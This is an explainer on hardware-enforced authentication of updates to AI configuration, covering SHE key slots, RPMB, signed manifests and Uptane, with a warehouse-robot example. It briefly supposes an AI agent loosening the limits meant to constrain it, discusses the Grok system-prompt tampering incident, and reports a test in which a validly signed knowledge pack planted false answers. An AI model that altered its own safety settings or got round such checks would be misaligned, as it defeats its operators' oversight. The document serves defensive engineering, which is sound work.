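# Hardware-enforced authentication of updates to safety-critical configuration in AI systems

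## What is a hardware write gate, and what could it guard in an AI system?

A hardware write gate is a circuit or small protected processor that sits between a computer's ordinary software and part of its storage. It allows a change to that storage only after a cryptographic check shows that the change comes from someone authorized to make it. Makers of cars, phones and servers use these gates to protect cryptographic keys and firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware.

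A server's BIOS, the first software to run on the main processor after power-on, is a well-documented case. *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* (Regenscheid, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a protected component handles an update. The component first copies the new BIOS image, which comes with a digital signature, to a place where nothing else can write, and then checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the component unlocks the flash memory, writes the image and locks the memory again before any outside code runs. If the signature is invalid, the old BIOS stays in place.

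AI systems also depend on stored data that limit or determine their behaviour, so anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour. Whether a gate designed for firmware could protect such data depends on what they are, how large they are and who might try to alter them.

### Settings, policy files and weights

A warehouse robot that moves pallets among human workers might have a two-byte maximum-speed setting, which its motor controller reads as 1,500 for 1.5 metres per second. A 20 KB policy file could list the zones the robot may enter and the instructions it must refuse. A model with 7 billion parameters could plan its movements. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) would take up 14 GB, 700,000 times the size of the policy file.

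A company might serve a trillion-parameter model to customers from a data centre. At the same precision, the model's weights fill 2 TB, divided among many chips and copied to many machines. The model also has settings, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks an answer. Its policy files include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation.

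| Protected object | Warehouse robot | Data-centre model |
|---|---|---|
| Settings (bytes) | Maximum speed | Filter thresholds, tool permissions |
| Policy files (kilobytes) | 20 KB of zones and rules | System prompt, filter rules |
| Weights (gigabytes to terabytes) | 14 GB | 2 TB |

The size of the protected copy determines where it can be stored. A security chip can hold the speed limit in its own memory, and some chips have room for a 20 KB file. No such chip can hold 14 GB of weights, so the weights have to stay in ordinary storage while the chip guards a short value that identifies them.

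The objects also differ in how much a correct copy contributes to safety. If the motor controller enforces the speed limit, the limit holds whatever the model computes, and an engineer can read the number and know what it does. Nobody can tell what 14 GB of weights will do by reading them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, point out that rules applied to text do not verify whether an action respects physical limits. They argue for hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands during execution. They describe such a system in four layers, where updates enter through the cloud layer at the top and harm occurs at the bottom, where the motors are. All three of the robot's protected objects can travel that route.

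### Proving where a change came from

A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, used as a fingerprint for data of any size. Changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different digest, according to NIST's glossary entry *Digital Fingerprint*. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns both the two-byte speed setting and the 14 GB of weights into 32 bytes. A matching digest shows that two pieces of data are the same, but not who supplied them, because anyone can compute a digest.

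A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. The sender computes the tag, and the receiving device, which holds the same key, computes it again and compares the two. Very small chips can do this computation, though the chip and the sender must agree on an exact message format. Because the key is shared, a thief who extracts it from one robot can forge commands to every robot that uses it, and, as TechTarget's *What is a message authentication code (MAC)?* explains, a MAC cannot prove which keyholder wrote a message.

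Digital signatures avoid this by using two keys. The signer signs with a private key, and the device needs only the matching public key to check the signature. An attacker who takes the robot apart and finds the public key can't use it to forge signatures. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, signatures protect the origin and integrity of data but not its confidentiality, so anyone who intercepts a signed policy file can still read it. The signature is computed on a digest of the data, so a signature over 2 TB of weights can be as short as one over the speed setting, although computing the digest takes longer for larger data.

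### The hardware that does the checking

Any chain of checks has to start with a component that nothing else checks. This component, called the root of trust, consists of the hardware and specially protected code on which all later checks depend. The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* says the root of trust is built with special care because no other part of the system can detect its misbehaviour. Vendors usually either make the code impossible to alter or have the root verify any change to itself before the change takes effect. Making the code unalterable gives stronger protection but prevents the vendor from fixing bugs in it.

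A hardware security module (HSM) is a protected processor that stores keys and performs cryptography apart from the main processor. Other software can request a signature or a MAC check from it without having access to the key. In a car, the HSM is often a block inside a control unit's chip, while in a data centre it may be a plug-in card or a separate box.

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a standardised security coprocessor, common in PCs and servers. It stores keys and measurements, which are digests of the software the machine has loaded, and can use them to give the machine an identity and report its state to others. A TPM controls access to its own small memory but is not in the path between the main processor and the disk, so installing one does not gate writes to a weights file on the disk.

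A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a main processor whose code and memory the operating system cannot read or alter. It lets a designer run sensitive code, such as a signature check, on the same fast chip as everything else. Arm's TrustZone is one example. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists TEEs among the components for enforcing rules on AI chips, along with secure memory and monotonic counters, which are stored numbers that can only increase.

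A write gate combines some of these parts with a lock on the storage. If a server has such a lock, Regenscheid requires that hardware enforce it, that it be engaged before any code outside the root of trust runs, and that only an authorised event, such as a system reset, release it.

### Before the write, at start-up or after loading

Designers can place a check at different moments, and the choice matters more for AI settings than for firmware.

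Checking data before it is written keeps bad data out of storage. Regenscheid reasons that a server with this protection does not need to verify its BIOS at each start, because nothing inauthentic can have been written. Where this protection is missing or unreliable, he asks for a check at every boot instead. An unauthorized write may then succeed, but if the stored BIOS fails the check, the machine does not run it and begins a recovery. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes the usual form of that recovery, in which a validated "golden" copy from secured memory replaces the damaged one.

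The two approaches protect BIOS code about equally well, since new code does nothing until the next restart. A setting, however, can take effect without a restart. Suppose an intruder overwrites the robot's speed limit and the motor controller rereads the value every second. The robot speeds up within a second, but a boot check finds the problem only at the next restart, and servers can run for months between restarts. The advantage of a check at loading is that it works on ordinary, unlocked storage. This makes it a natural candidate for weights, which are too large for the chip and must be loaded before the system can use them.

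Attestation comes later still. The hardware records digests of what the machine has loaded, signs the list and sends it to another party, who compares it with the values they expect. This doesn't stop altered software from running, so it helps only if someone reads the report and acts on it, for example by keeping customer traffic away from a server whose weights have the wrong digest. Changes made in memory after loading can escape all of these checks.

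Existing server practice also protects code more firmly than settings. Regenscheid's guidelines recommend write protection for the rest of the flash but exclude the BIOS's configuration data. A later NIST draft, whose final version the agency announced in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), does cover "critical data". These are settings and policies that persist when the power is off, change how a device behaves and must be valid for the device to stay secure. By analogy, the robot's speed limit and policy file would qualify.

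Even so, the draft's rules are looser for critical data than for firmware. Firmware images must carry a digital signature. Changes to critical data must pass through a defined interface, be well-formed and have an administrator's authorisation, but cryptographic authentication of the data is optional. NIST's practical reason is that operating systems and device drivers are built to change many settings. It concedes that a malicious program may therefore use the proper interface to make a well-formed but wrong change. If the robot's interface accepts any speed limit up to 3 metres per second, it will accept 3 on a site where the safe limit is 1.5. A manufacturer could write the limit into the firmware itself, since the draft classes hard-coded values as code, but every adjustment would then require a firmware update.

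### Why ordinary software cannot do this job

A program running under the operating system can verify signatures reliably only if the operating system is not compromised. An attacker who controls the operating system can alter both the checking program and the data it guards, because both are files on that machine. The attacker can replace the program with one that approves everything, swap the stored public key for their own, or leave the check alone and write to the disk by another route.

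NIST's draft therefore requires that software running under the operating system be unable to interfere with the root of trust, and that the root of trust treat any input from that software as untrusted. This is why the BIOS sequence copies the image out of ordinary memory before verifying it. Otherwise, an attacker could present a valid image for the check and substitute another before the write. The working memory must also be isolated, and the draft rules out subtler interference, such as preventing the protected code from running.

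Every other path to the storage needs the same check. Many servers contain a service processor, a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the machine remotely and can often update firmware by itself. Regenscheid's principle of non-bypassability requires that no such component be able to bypass the check. In *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026) review trust mechanisms for AI devices in the field and judge software-only ones insufficient where adversaries are active or can reach the hardware. Because their paper is a survey, it supports the general case for hardware protection more than any particular estimate of the benefit.

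Hardware protection also leaves some routes open. Regenscheid's guidelines do not cover supply-chain tampering or physical replacement of the BIOS chip, and they allow an optional procedure for an administrator at the machine to install an unsigned image. A robot on a warehouse floor is more exposed to physical access than a server in a locked room.

### Who might make an unauthorised change

A remote attacker reaches the system over a network, typically through the channel that delivers updates, and may want to alter or replace the model. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi count both among the threats to AI on small devices, along with the insertion of hidden backdoors. Signatures work best against a remote attacker because the attacker does not have the private key.

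A compromised host is harder to defend against because the attacker already controls the operating system of the robot or server, and any request that reaches the gate may come from the attacker. The gate can still reject a forged change, as long as it doesn't rely on anything the host reports.

An AI agent with write access to its own settings could loosen the limits meant to constrain it, whether by mistake or by design.

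Insiders have legitimate access, and sometimes a legitimate key. Elon Musk's company xAI had such a case with its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. In mid-May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI acknowledged that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an episode that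 February, in which Grok briefly censored some sources.

The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from modifying a prompt without review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock. It did not explain technically how the change had got through, so outsiders cannot tell whether a write gate would have stopped it. A gate that required a reviewer's signature would have blocked an employee who only had access to the file, but not one who held the signing key, and it would not have blocked a harmful prompt that the reviewers had approved. Readers on GitHub also cannot tell whether the published prompt is the one the servers have loaded, though an attestation that included the prompt's digest could let them check.

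## How does a security chip check a MAC before it writes?

To check a MAC before writing, a chip needs a secret key already stored on it and an agreed layout for the bytes the tag covers. It also needs a way to distinguish a new message from a recording of an old one, because the tag on a recorded message is still correct. Two examples now in use are the Secure Hardware Extension (SHE), which protects cryptographic keys in car control units, and the Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB), which protects a small region of the flash storage in phones and other embedded computers. The warehouse robot could use either, although only RPMB can store its speed limit directly.

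### How a car's control unit accepts a new key

SHE is a block of circuitry on the same chip as a control unit's main processor. According to wolfSSL, a vendor of cryptographic software, a carmakers' consortium called HIS developed it. The industry partnership AUTOSAR now publishes the design. Its *Specification of Secure Hardware Extensions* (2021) divides SHE into protected memory, a circuit for the AES cipher, and control logic that connects both to the main processor.

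The protected memory consists of slots. A typical slot holds a 128-bit key, up to five flags that restrict the key's use, and a 28-bit counter. Software on the main processor can use SHE to encrypt or authenticate data with a key but cannot read the key.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace the key in slot 4 of one robot's controller. The manufacturer's server must have an authorising key, which for this slot can be either the current key or the chip's master key. The server sends three messages, M1 to M3, and receives M4 and M5 back. The byte sizes below come from wolfSSL's *wc_she.h*, the documentation for a software implementation.

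| Message | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 16 bytes | The chip's 120-bit device number, the number of the slot to change, and the number of the slot holding the authorising key |
| M2 | 32 bytes | The new counter value, the flags, 95 zero bits and the new key, all encrypted with key K1 |
| M3 | 16 bytes | A MAC over M1 and M2, computed with key K2 |
| M4 | 32 bytes | The device number, both slot numbers, and the stored counter encrypted with key K3 |
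| M5 | 16 bytes | A MAC over M4, computed with key K4 |

The server derives K1 and K2 from the authorising key through a one-way calculation called the Miyaguchi-Preneel construction. Let K be the authorising key, C a published 128-bit constant, and E(k, x) the AES encryption of block x with key k. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which compares two blocks bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The server calculates:

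h₁ = E(0, K) ⊕ K

h₂ = E(h₁, C) ⊕ C ⊕ h₁

The derived key is h₂. The constants for K1 and K2 differ in a single digit, which is enough to produce unrelated keys. Nobody can feasibly run the calculation backwards, so someone who learned K1 would still not know the authorising key or K2.

When the three messages arrive, SHE works through the following steps:

1. It looks at the write-protection flag of the slot to be changed. If the flag is on, the update stops there, even if the sender knows every key in the chip. Nobody can turn this flag off again.
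2. It looks up the authorising key, derives K2 from it, computes the MAC over M1 and M2, and compares the result with M3.
3. It compares the device number in M1 with its own. A device number of zero is a wildcard that matches every chip, unless a flag on the slot forbids wildcards.
4. It derives K1, decrypts M2 and compares the new counter value with the one stored in the slot. The new value must be strictly greater.
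5. It stores the new key, flags and counter. A power failure during this step must leave either the old value or the new one in the slot, never a mixture.

SHE checks the MAC before decryption, so it never interprets an encrypted field that an attacker has altered. The counter prevents an attacker from replaying an old update, because the slot already contains that counter value or a higher one. Each slot has its own counter, so updating one key does not affect messages meant for another. When several chips share an authorising key, the device number prevents a message for one robot from working on another.

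These checks still work on a chip that has failed its start-up check or has a debugger attached, even though either condition can lock keys against ordinary use. AUTOSAR reasons that the update is authentic and confidential by itself. This lets a manufacturer replace the keys on a robot whose software is damaged without repairing the software first.

The server uses M4 and M5 to check that the write succeeded. SHE derives K3 and K4 from the new key, using the same calculation as before, so a chip that did not receive the new key cannot produce the correct M4 and M5. The server also knows the new key, so it can compute the expected values in advance and compare them with the reply. This check is reliable only if nobody else knows the new key, since anyone who did could compute the reply. If no reply arrives, the server cannot tell whether the write failed or someone blocked the reply.

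AUTOSAR publishes a complete test case that engineers can use to check their implementations. It uses device number 1, slot 4 and the master key in slot 1, so the last three digits of M1 in hexadecimal are 1, 4 and 1. The first half of M4 repeats M1.

This check requires the chip to already hold a secret, but a new chip's slots are all empty. An empty slot can authorise an update only to itself, and the chip's data sheet gives the value that counts as empty. Anyone who reaches a new chip before its owner can use that value to install their own master key, so the manufacturer has to load the first keys in a place it trusts.

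### Protecting a setting that SHE cannot store

SHE's MAC check protects its key slots and one other value, the boot MAC. SHE uses this reference tag to verify the start-up software each time the control unit restarts. The tag is not secret, but SHE stores it in a slot and updates it through the same messages it uses for keys.

The chip has no slot for a speed limit. A two-byte limit would fit in a 128-bit slot, but the main processor has no command for reading a slot back, so the motor controller could not get the value. The manufacturer has to keep the limit in ordinary memory and protect it indirectly.

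One way is to store the speed limit with a MAC computed under one of SHE's keys. Before using the limit, the motor controller uses SHE to verify the MAC. An intruder who controls the main processor can bypass this protection without learning the key. In the AUTOSAR specification, a single flag lets a key both generate and verify MACs, so the intruder can use SHE to generate a valid MAC for a limit of 3 metres per second.

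Some chips close this gap with an extra flag. In *HSE S32K312 SHE based secure boot*, a support staff member at the chipmaker NXP explained that SHE defines five flags and that NXP's chips can add a sixth, VERIFY_ONLY. If the robot's key has this flag, only the manufacturer's server can produce new tags.

However, the server's old tags remain valid. If the limit was once 3 metres per second, an intruder who kept a copy of that setting and its tag can restore both. The manufacturer could prevent this by loading a new key with every change of the limit, because SHE's counter would stop anyone from reloading the old key. But this would quickly use up the slot's endurance, since AUTOSAR requires chipmakers to guarantee only 100 successful writes per slot.

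Another way is to put the speed limit in the memory that the boot MAC covers. AUTOSAR notes that this memory can be a data section if it begins with an instruction to jump to the application. Changing the limit then requires a new boot MAC, which has to pass through M1 to M3, and the counter prevents anyone from restoring the old one. The robot's 20 KB policy file fits as well, since the specification requires SHE to check at least 32 KB in under 10 milliseconds.

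If the boot check fails, SHE records the failure and locks the keys flagged for locking, but the main processor keeps running. A robot with an altered speed limit would still start up and drive, unless its software needed one of the locked keys. AUTOSAR describes a stricter mode, in which the processor does not start software that fails the check, but the specification makes this mode optional. Neither mode detects changes that an intruder makes after start-up.

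Some larger security modules are programmable. *Secure Automotive On-Board Protocols*, by Idrees, Schweppe and colleagues, describes light, medium and full versions of an automotive HSM, known as the EVITA classes after the European research project that developed them. The light version suits sensors and actuators and has AES but no programmable processor. The medium version, for ordinary control units, adds a programmable processor and sixteen 64-bit counters. The full version adds fast public-key cryptography for communication outside the vehicle, including over-the-air updates. All three support SHE commands, and their keys have separate permissions for generating and verifying tags. With a medium or full HSM, a manufacturer could program its own check on changes to settings such as the speed limit.

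### The limit of 128 bits

SHE's update messages can carry only 128-bit keys. *Cryptographic key update system for updating 256-bit cryptographic keys*, a patent, argues that security against quantum computers requires keys of at least 256 bits. Putting a longer key into M2 would not be enough, because an attacker who could break the 128-bit K1 could decrypt M2 and read the new key.

The patent therefore enlarges M2 to 48 bytes and derives a 256-bit K1 with a different one-way function. In one variant, the MACs in M3 and M5 stay at 128 bits. Other variants lengthen the MAC in M5, or both MACs, in case an attacker records the messages and tries to work out a key later. The system can also remain compatible with old chips by using two of the zero bits in M2 to indicate the key lengths.

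If the one-way function derives a 256-bit K1 from a robot's existing 128-bit authorising key, K1 is only as strong as that key, because an attacker who could search through all 128-bit keys would find the authorising key and compute K1 from it. Full 256-bit strength requires a 256-bit authorising key, which the manufacturer would have to load by some other protected route.

The published standard does not include what the patent proposes. AUTOSAR's *List of known Issues of Secure Hardware Extensions* (2024) contains only corrections from 2009, none of which changes the update messages.

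### Changing the robot's speed limit through RPMB

With RPMB, the storage chip checks the MAC. Many phones and embedded computers use eMMC storage, which combines flash memory and its controller in one package. Part of this memory can be an RPMB partition, and the controller accepts writes to that partition only with a valid MAC. Some UFS and NVMe storage devices offer the same feature. Unlike SHE, RPMB stores ordinary data that software can read back.

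According to Prado's *RPMB, a secret place inside the eMMC*, the partition contains a 32-byte key, a 4-byte write counter and a data area. The data area is a multiple of 128 KB, up to 16 MB. The limit is 16 MB because the message format uses a 2-byte address, which can distinguish 65,536 blocks of 256 bytes each. The robot's policy file would take up about 80 blocks. The robot's 14 GB of weights would need more than 800 partitions of the maximum size, but their 32-byte digest fits in one block.

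The storage chip accepts its key only once, and after that no software can read, erase or replace the key. As with SHE, the manufacturer normally installs the key on the production line because the chip has no earlier secret for checking who is installing it. The robot's processor also needs a copy of the key. Prado recommends storing that copy encrypted and using it only inside a TEE, because using the key in ordinary Linux would expose it to an attacker there.

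Suppose the site manager wants to lower the robot's speed limit from 1,500 to 1,200 millimetres per second. The limit is in the block at address 16, and the partition's write counter is at 41. The TEE first reads the counter and the block's current contents, since it must send a whole block even to change two bytes. It then fills in a request in the format that NXP's *i.MX RT eMMC RPMB Enablement* (2023) describes.

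| Field | Size | Value in this request |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 256 bytes | 1,200, followed by the rest of the block |
| Nonce | 16 bytes | Zeros |
| Write counter | 4 bytes | 41 |
| Address | 2 bytes | 16 |
| Block count | 2 bytes | 1 |
| Result | 2 bytes | 0 |
| Request type | 2 bytes | 3, meaning an authenticated write |
| MAC | 32 bytes | Computed over all the fields above |

The TEE computes the MAC by applying HMAC-SHA-256, a keyed hash, to the 284 bytes from the data field to the request type. The MAC and 196 bytes of padding bring the request to 512 bytes, and a short checksum for detecting transmission errors follows. The MAC doesn't cover the padding or the checksum.

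The storage chip computes the MAC itself with its own copy of the key. If the two MACs match and the counter in the request equals the chip's own, the chip writes the block and raises its counter to 42. The TEE can also send several blocks in one request, with a single MAC in the last part that covers them all.

An attacker who controls the robot's operating system but not the TEE can send requests to the storage chip. To forge a request that sets the limit to 3,000 without the key, the attacker has to guess a 256-bit tag, with a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of success on each attempt. Copying the tag from a genuine request does not help, because the chip computes a different tag for different data.

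The attacker might instead replay an old request. Months earlier, when the robot worked in an empty hall, its operator set the limit to 3,000 with a request that contained the counter value 17. The attacker recorded that request, and its tag still matches its contents. The chip rejects it because the counter is now at 42. If the attacker changes the 17 to 42, the tag no longer matches.

Redirecting a genuine message fails for a similar reason. Suppose the next block, at address 17, holds the minimum distance the robot must keep from people. The attacker intercepts the new request before it reaches the chip and changes its address from 16 to 17, hoping to overwrite the distance with the speed limit. The MAC covers the address, so the chip rejects the altered request. But if the TEE's own software mistakenly fills in address 17, the MAC is valid and the chip overwrites the distance.

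An attacker who intercepts a request can also hold it back and deliver it later. The counter shows the order of messages but not when they were sent, so the request with counter 41 stays valid until another write succeeds. SHE has the same weakness, because a delayed update works until the slot's counter reaches the number in the update.

SHE accepts any counter value higher than the stored one, so a manufacturer can prepare updates for a whole fleet in advance. But an RPMB request must contain the current value, which changes with every write anywhere in the partition, so someone has to read the counter from each robot shortly before making the request.

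RPMB requests also have no field for a device number. If a manufacturer gave every robot the same key, a request recorded at one robot would work on any other robot whose counter had the same value. Giving each device its own key prevents this.

### Reading the limit back

The write check keeps a false limit out of the partition, but it doesn't ensure that the motor controller receives the stored limit. An attacker who can interfere with traffic between the storage chip and the processor could answer a read with the old limit of 3,000 without changing the stored value.

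An authenticated read prevents this with a nonce, a random number that the TEE uses once. The TEE sends a 16-byte nonce with its request, and the storage chip returns the data with a MAC that covers the data and the nonce. The TEE recomputes the MAC and rejects the answer if the two MACs do not match. A recorded answer contains an old nonce, so it fails the check.

The storage chip does not enforce this. As Prado notes, software without the key can still read the partition, but it cannot tell whether the data are genuine. Because reading needs no key, RPMB does not keep data secret, and a manufacturer that wants to hide its policy file must encrypt it first. In the robot, the TEE has to check each read and pass the limit to the motor controller by a path that the operating system cannot alter. If the motor controller took the limit from an unchecked read, the robot might not use the protected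 value.

The same authentication can also control changes to write-protection settings and to the partitions that hold boot code, as the SD Association's *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)* describes for SD memory cards. A manufacturer could therefore keep software too large for the RPMB partition in ordinary write-protected memory and require a valid MAC to change that protection.

### What a shared secret costs

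Idrees and colleagues note that the verifiers of a MAC also hold the secret key, so anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one unless another mechanism stops them. The key that the robot's TEE uses to check the speed limit can therefore also be used to change it. RPMB protects the limit from the operating system and from an AI agent running there, but an attacker who takes over the TEE can write any limit. An attacker who controls only the operating system can do the same, without seeing the key, if the TEE's program makes a valid request for whatever limit the operating system asks for. The program needs its own rule for deciding which changes to accept, such as checking the manufacturer's digital signature before it computes the MAC.

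A manufacturer that wants to create RPMB requests on its own server must keep a copy of every robot's key, and a thief who steals those copies can forge requests for the whole fleet. NXP's example code instead generates the key inside the robot's processor and stores it there encrypted. This leaves no list of keys to steal, but the manufacturer must rely on the robot's processor to authorise changes. The SD Association expects manufacturers to use RPMB mainly for specific cards paired with specific hosts, where sharing a secret is simplest.

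A verify-only flag, like the one NXP adds to SHE, lets a key check tags but not create them, but only while the chip enforces the flag. Someone who extracts the key can compute tags on another computer. AUTOSAR does not require SHE to resist physical attacks such as opening the chip, measuring its power consumption or disturbing its operation to cause errors. A manufacturer can replace a stolen SHE key unless the thief also has the master key or the slot is write-protected. A stolen RPMB key stays valid until the robot's storage chip is replaced.

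## How do signed updates work, and what must be signed besides the content?

Digital signatures avoid the shared secret that weakens SHE and RPMB, and the manufacturer can keep the private key on a computer that never connects to a network. But a signature on a file proves only that the keyholder once approved those bytes, so the manufacturer must also sign information showing that the file is the latest version, is meant for this robot, and works with the robot's other files.

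### From the signing key to a running update

Suppose the manufacturer has revised the warehouse robot's policy file and lowered the robot's speed limit to match. The robot is running release 7, and the new files make up release 8.

1. Engineers write a manifest, which lists the update's files with the length and digest of each, the release number, an expiry date and the robot models that should install it.
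2. They take the manifest to the offline computer, which signs it with the private key. One signature covers the whole update, because the manifest contains the digests of both files.
3. They upload everything to an ordinary server. An attacker who controls the server or the network can block the update but cannot alter it without breaking the signature or a digest.
4. The robot downloads the manifest and checks its signature. It then downloads the files into an inactive slot, a part of storage that the running software does not use, and stops if a file exceeds its listed length.
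5. The robot computes the digest of each file and compares it with the manifest.
6. It compares the release number with a monotonic counter in protected storage. The counter is at 7, so release 8 passes.
7. It changes a small marker that determines which slot the start-up code uses, and restarts.
8. If release 8 passes a self-test, the robot raises the counter to 8. If it fails, the start-up code goes back to the old slot.

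*Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (2021) describes the same core sequence for small networked devices. A device fetches the update and its manifest from a repository, verifies the signature and the digest, and then installs the update or drops it.

The robot raises its counter only after the self-test. If it did so earlier, it would have to reject its own working copy of release 7 and could not recover from a faulty release 8. However, an attacker can still get release 7 accepted until the test ends, so the test should be short.

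To recover, a device also needs somewhere to keep the old version. *ASSURED* (2018), a design for updating embedded devices, criticises an earlier method that erases a device's whole memory before each update, because the device has nothing to return to if the update fails. Some devices store the new version on a separate chip first. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes one scheme in which the device collects the entire update in external flash before copying it to the memory where it runs.

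The smallest controllers have no room for a second copy of their software. Uptane, an open standard for software updates in road vehicles, lets such a controller overwrite its current software with the download and check it afterwards, but recommends first saving a backup elsewhere in the vehicle. Because this check can't stop bad software from being written, the controller must not run software that fails it. For the robot, a second slot would take only 20 KB for the policy file but another 14 GB for the weights.

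### The attack that each field prevents

*A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things Devices* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022) sets out what a manifest should contain and which threats justify each field. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet technical standards, published it. Four kinds of field matter most for the robot.

**The release number** prevents rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an older version that is validly signed but known to be unsafe. For example, release 5 might have let the robot into a loading dock where people now work. Its signature is still valid, but the robot rejects it because 5 is lower than the counter's value. The signed number works only with the counter, because the robot needs a reliable record of what it has already installed. A manufacturer that wants to restore the rules of release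 5 can sign them again as release 9.

**The expiry date** addresses what Uptane calls a freeze attack, in which an attacker who controls the robot's network connection keeps offering release 7 after release 8 has come out. Release 7 has a valid signature and its number is not below the counter, so it passes both checks. But if its manifest expires after 30 days, the robot can detect that it has received no current information and raise an alarm. The robot still won't have release 8, and the manufacturer has to decide whether a robot with expired rules should keep working, slow down or stop. The manufacturer must also sign a fresh manifest every few weeks, even when nothing has changed.

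Signing the **device identity** prevents an authentic update from being installed on the wrong machine. A limit of 2 metres per second may be safe for a light robot but not for a heavier model that needs longer to brake. Moran and his co-authors include identifiers for the vendor and the class of device, and Uptane adds the serial number of the individual controller. Uptane requires a vehicle identifier even in a message that lists no updates. Without it, an attacker could record the message sent to an up-to-date car and replay it to a car that needs an update.

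**A signed list of the component versions that belong together** prevents an attacker from combining parts of different releases. Suppose release 8 renumbers the warehouse zones in both the map and the policy file. An attacker who delivers the new policy file with the old map could send the robot into a forbidden zone, even though both files have valid signatures. AI systems have many such dependencies. For example, a filter threshold chosen for one version of a model may block too little with the next. For delta updates, which carry only what changed since the previous version, the IETF model also has a field for the digest of the file that must already be on the device.

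### A test on a Raspberry Pi 5

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested how much these fields add to a signature. They ran a language model on an offline Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. The model answered questions from a "knowledge pack", which contained a search index and 950 passages based on Wikipedia. The index depended on an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages similar to a question.

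Each pack had a digitally signed manifest of SHA-256 digests. For the update tests, the researchers added a pack identifier, a sequence number, an expiry time, details of the embedding model and the identifier of the signing key. The board stored its installed sequence number, the publisher's current public key and an older public key that the publisher had revoked.

Of the two verifiers compared, the baseline accepted a pack if either stored key had signed the manifest and every file matched its digest. The layered verifier used only the key named in the manifest and rejected that key if the publisher had revoked it. It also required a higher sequence number, an expiry time still in the future and a compatible embedding model.

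| Attack | Baseline | Layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Signature from an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
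| Pack signed with the revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with the revoked key but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected |

Both verifiers also correctly accepted a valid newer pack. The median time to verify it was 4.53 milliseconds for the baseline and 4.55 milliseconds for the layered verifier. A small difference is expected because both verifiers read and hash the same files, and the extra checks only compare a few short values. Computing the embeddings for the passages on the board took 28.8 minutes, and loading a finished pack took about 2.7 seconds. This gives publishers good reason to build packs on a faster machine and leave only the verification to the device.

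The last attack in the table defeated the first version of the layered verifier, which checked the signature with any trusted key but checked revocation only for the key named in the manifest. The researchers found the flaw during review, corrected it and repeated all the update tests.

The expiry check depends on the board's clock. An attacker can set the clock back to make an expired pack look current, or forward to make the device reject valid packs. Sequence numbers still let the device reject older packs when the clock is wrong, but they don't let it detect that someone is withholding newer ones. Uptane therefore requires every vehicle controller to have a secure source of time, or at least a recent attestation of the time. A robot that spends months without a network connection would need a protected clock that keeps running when the main power is off.

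Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also assumed that an attacker could not reset the stored sequence number and that the device would activate the same bytes it had verified. They tested neither assumption. Hardware such as an RPMB partition could protect the number, but they measured the verifier's logic and speed, not the strength of any such hardware. They tested only one board, against a fixed set of attacks they had chosen.

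A final test used a pack with false content and a valid signature from the publisher's current key. The researchers chose 30 questions that the model had answered correctly and, for each one, added five passages containing a wrong answer. Both verifiers accepted the pack. The model then gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one. Checking whether the retrieved passages supported each answer reduced the number of planted answers only from 14 to 13, since the planted passages did support them. None of the manifest's fields protects against an attacker who can get a pack signed.

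### How Uptane limits the damage from a stolen key

Uptane therefore divides the power to sign among several roles, each with its own keys:

- **Root** signs the list of public keys for all the roles and can revoke them.
- **Targets** signs the digest and length of each software image.
- **Snapshot** signs the version numbers of all the Targets files that belong together.
- **Timestamp** signs a short statement of which Snapshot file is the latest.

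A thief who has only the Timestamp key can keep presenting an old release as current but cannot introduce new software, because that would require a signature from Targets. The manufacturer can therefore keep the Timestamp key on a networked computer and sign with it often, while the Root keys stay offline. Each role can also require signatures from several keys. To replace the Root keys, the manufacturer needs enough signatures from both the old set and the new set, so a car that trusts the old keys can verify the change.

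The manufacturer also runs two separate repositories, each with all four roles. People control the Image repository, which holds the software and changes fairly rarely. The Director repository is mostly automated, and it looks up what each vehicle has installed and signs instructions for that vehicle on demand. The vehicle's main controller installs an image only if both repositories list the same digest and length for it.

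An attacker who takes over only the Director can order a car to install an image only if the Image repository also lists it. That image could be old and vulnerable, so the standard recommends a release counter that must match in both repositories and must not decrease. An attacker who takes over only the Image repository can sign malicious software, but the Director will not instruct any car to install it. For the warehouse robot, the Image repository could hold approved policy files, and the Director could assign them to individual robots.

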